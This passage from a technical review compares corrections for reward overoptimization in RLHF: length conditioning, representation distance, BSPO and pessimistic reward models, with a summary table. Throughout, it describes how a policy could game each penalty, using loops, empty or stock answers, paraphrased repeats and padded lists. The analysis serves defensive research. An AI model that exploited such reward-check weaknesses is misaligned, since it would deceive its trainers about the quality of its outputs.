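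Neither study used a retrained model to score a policy. If someone did, the policy might produce numbered copies or paraphrases, since DITTO's artificial loops contain only exact copies. It could also stop repeating and write a stock answer, such as "I don't know" or a copyright notice. None of these repetition penalties would apply to an answer like that, because it need appear only once. They also measure repetition only within a single text, so they would miss a word like "galactic" that appears once in every story.

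### Conditioning on length or another attribute

Yoshida and colleagues keep the search for probable text but restrict it to outputs with a desired attribute. For an attribute A with the desired value a, they look for

argmax P(y | x, A(y) = a)

With length as the attribute, this fixes empty outputs. In one Chinese–English example, the empty translation had the highest log-probability, −7.91. The best four-token translation was "Four people died", at −9.22, and the best twelve-token translation was a full sentence about the bombing of a Thai tourist zone, at −9.60.

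Exact search was too slow for longer outputs, so Yoshida and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate whether an unfinished output would have the right attribute once complete. They added the logarithm of that estimate to the usual beam-search score. The guided search scored 63.9 on BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity to a reference, when the target length was that of the human translation. A search that only forced the length scored 59.9. A real translation system would have to predict the right length first, because it would have no human translation to take it from.

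For LLaMA-7B, which had several kinds of bad output, the attribute was a passing score from a reward model. People preferred the guided output for 55.0% of prompts and ordinary beam search for 30.5%, with ties on the rest. The method is useful for search but circular as a correction for RLHF, because it uses a reward model to identify which probable texts are bad, and the likelihood penalty is meant to catch the reward model's mistakes.

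Conditioning also changes less than it might seem to. For every output with the required attribute,

log P(y | x, A(y) = a) = log P(y | x) − log P(A = a | x)

and the last term is the same for all of them. Conditioning excludes some outputs and leaves the rest in their old order. If the required length is several hundred tokens, a loop may well be the most probable text that remains. The exact searches stopped at 12 tokens, where a loop has little room to develop, and the likelihood-trap ratings already found repetition among continuations of a fixed 30 tokens.

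Comparing each answer only with others of the same length makes the problem worse if the policy can choose its own length. The empty answer is the only answer of length zero, so its probability among answers of that length is 1 and its surprisal is zero, the best possible score. The designer therefore has to set the length instead of leaving it to the policy.

### Distance in representation space

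Instead of asking how probable an answer is, a penalty can measure how far the answer lies from ordinary ones inside a neural network. If the network represents an answer as a vector h, and ordinary answers have mean μ and covariance Σ, one common measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The results of Miao and colleagues (2025) and Yu and colleagues (2026), described earlier, suggest that measures of this kind can expose overrated answers. But Yu and colleagues tested their penalty only by choosing the best of up to 512 answers, a weaker form of optimization than training. Accuracy on mathematics problems also doesn't show how the penalty would treat a loop or a template.

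Half of D² is, apart from a constant, the surprisal of h under a normal distribution, so a penalty that grows with D² is still a likelihood penalty, applied to representations instead of words. With 100 dimensions, ordinary answers have a D² of about 100, but a policy can keep gaining reward by reducing D² toward zero, which moves its answers closer to the center than any ordinary answer. Such answers would be atypical even if they weren't bland. Penalizing only distances beyond the normal range would remove this incentive.

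The penalty also depends on which features of the text the network represents. If the network compresses text in a way that ignores repetition, a looping answer would have nearly the same representation as the same answer without the loop.

### Behavior-supported regularization

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* asks whether each token in an answer could have come from the reward model's training data. Its method, BSPO, estimates β(a | s), the probability of token a after text s in those data. It then changes the rule for estimating the long-term value Q of choosing that token:

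if β(a | s) > 0, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

otherwise, Q(s, a) = r_min / (1 − γ)

Here s′ is the text after adding the token, a′ is the policy's next choice, γ is the discount factor and r_min is the lowest possible reward. An unsupported token gets the lowest value any continuation could have, and a supported one keeps its normal estimate.

The reward model was more reliable when answers contained only supported tokens. In those cases, it agreed with a stronger model, used in place of human judges, on 75.9% of comparisons. Agreement fell to 58.1% when answers contained unsupported tokens. In reinforcement-learning experiments, BSPO prevented overoptimization better than the methods it was compared with.

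BSPO still uses next-token probabilities, but only to decide whether a token is allowed. A policy gains nothing by making an allowed token more predictable, so the method avoids the main fault of a raw likelihood penalty. However, it doesn't discourage loops. Once a sentence has repeated a few times, the model estimating β probably gives each token of the next copy more than enough probability to be allowed. The agreement figures don't separate degenerate answers from other answers, so they don't show how often this happens.

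The opposite error is also possible. A correct medical answer could look unsupported because it contains one rare drug name that never occurs in the preference data. Language models give every token a probability above zero, so in practice the designer has to choose a threshold below which a probability is treated as zero.

### Pessimistic reward models

Pessimism can also be applied to the reward itself. In its simplest form, the policy receives

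r_low(y) = min r(y), over all reward models r that fit the comparisons well

An answer then scores highly only if every plausible reading of the preference data supports it. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) retrained a reward model with the same aim. It succeeded under optimization without a KL penalty, but they measured only the overall quality of summaries, which leave less room for repetitive loops than essays or long reasoning.

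Taking the minimum score from several reward models helps against degenerate text only when the models disagree about it. If three models score a looping answer 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5, the minimum is low and the answer is rejected. But if all three learned from the same comparisons, none of which contained a loop, they might score it 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the minimum would still be high. The BSPO paper raises this objection to ensembles of reward models, which may all make the same errors on unfamiliar answers. Retraining against answers that a policy has found is more likely to expose such an error, provided the policy finds the loop before training ends.

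### Comparison

The last column covers only the experiments described here.

| Correction | Degenerate text it catches | Good text it may penalize | Tested under optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper cutoff | Plain loops, copied prompts | Short or highly predictable correct answers | No; filtered samples |
| Two-sided typicality | Text with unusually low average surprisal | Accurate quotations, very inventive prose | No; fixed sets of images |
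| Likelihood ratio | Generic replies | Answers that need common wording | Choice of replies only |
| Compressed size | Loops, random padding | Songs with refrains, repetitive code | No; fixed sets of images |
| 40-token repetition penalty | Long exact repeats | Restated equations, quoted code | Yes, against a length reward |
| Lempel-Ziv penalty | Loops within 512 tokens | Repetition that the user requested | No; applied during decoding |
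| Unlikelihood training, DITTO | Repeated phrases or sentences | Recurring names (unlikelihood), refrains (DITTO) | Not as a scorer for a policy |
| Length conditioning | Empty and truncated answers | Answers that suit another length | Search only |
| Representation distance | Answers far from ordinary ones | Correct answers in a new form | Best of up to 512 answers |
| BSPO | Answers with unsupported tokens | Answers with rare names or terms | Yes, in reinforcement learning |
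| Pessimistic reward | Answers on which plausible reward models disagree | Good answers unlike the comparisons | Yes, without a KL penalty |

Combining corrections would close some of these gaps. A Lempel-Ziv penalty would catch the loop in a padded answer that passes a typicality test, and BSPO would probably reject the random tokens. But a numbered list of 30 tips for a basil plant, all saying in slightly different words that it needs light, could pass most of the tests in the table. It has a reasonable length, no long exact repeats and ordinary vocabulary, and a few unusual adjectives could bring its surprisal up to normal. A reward model would have to give the list a low score for being useless, which is more likely if annotators have rejected similar lists.
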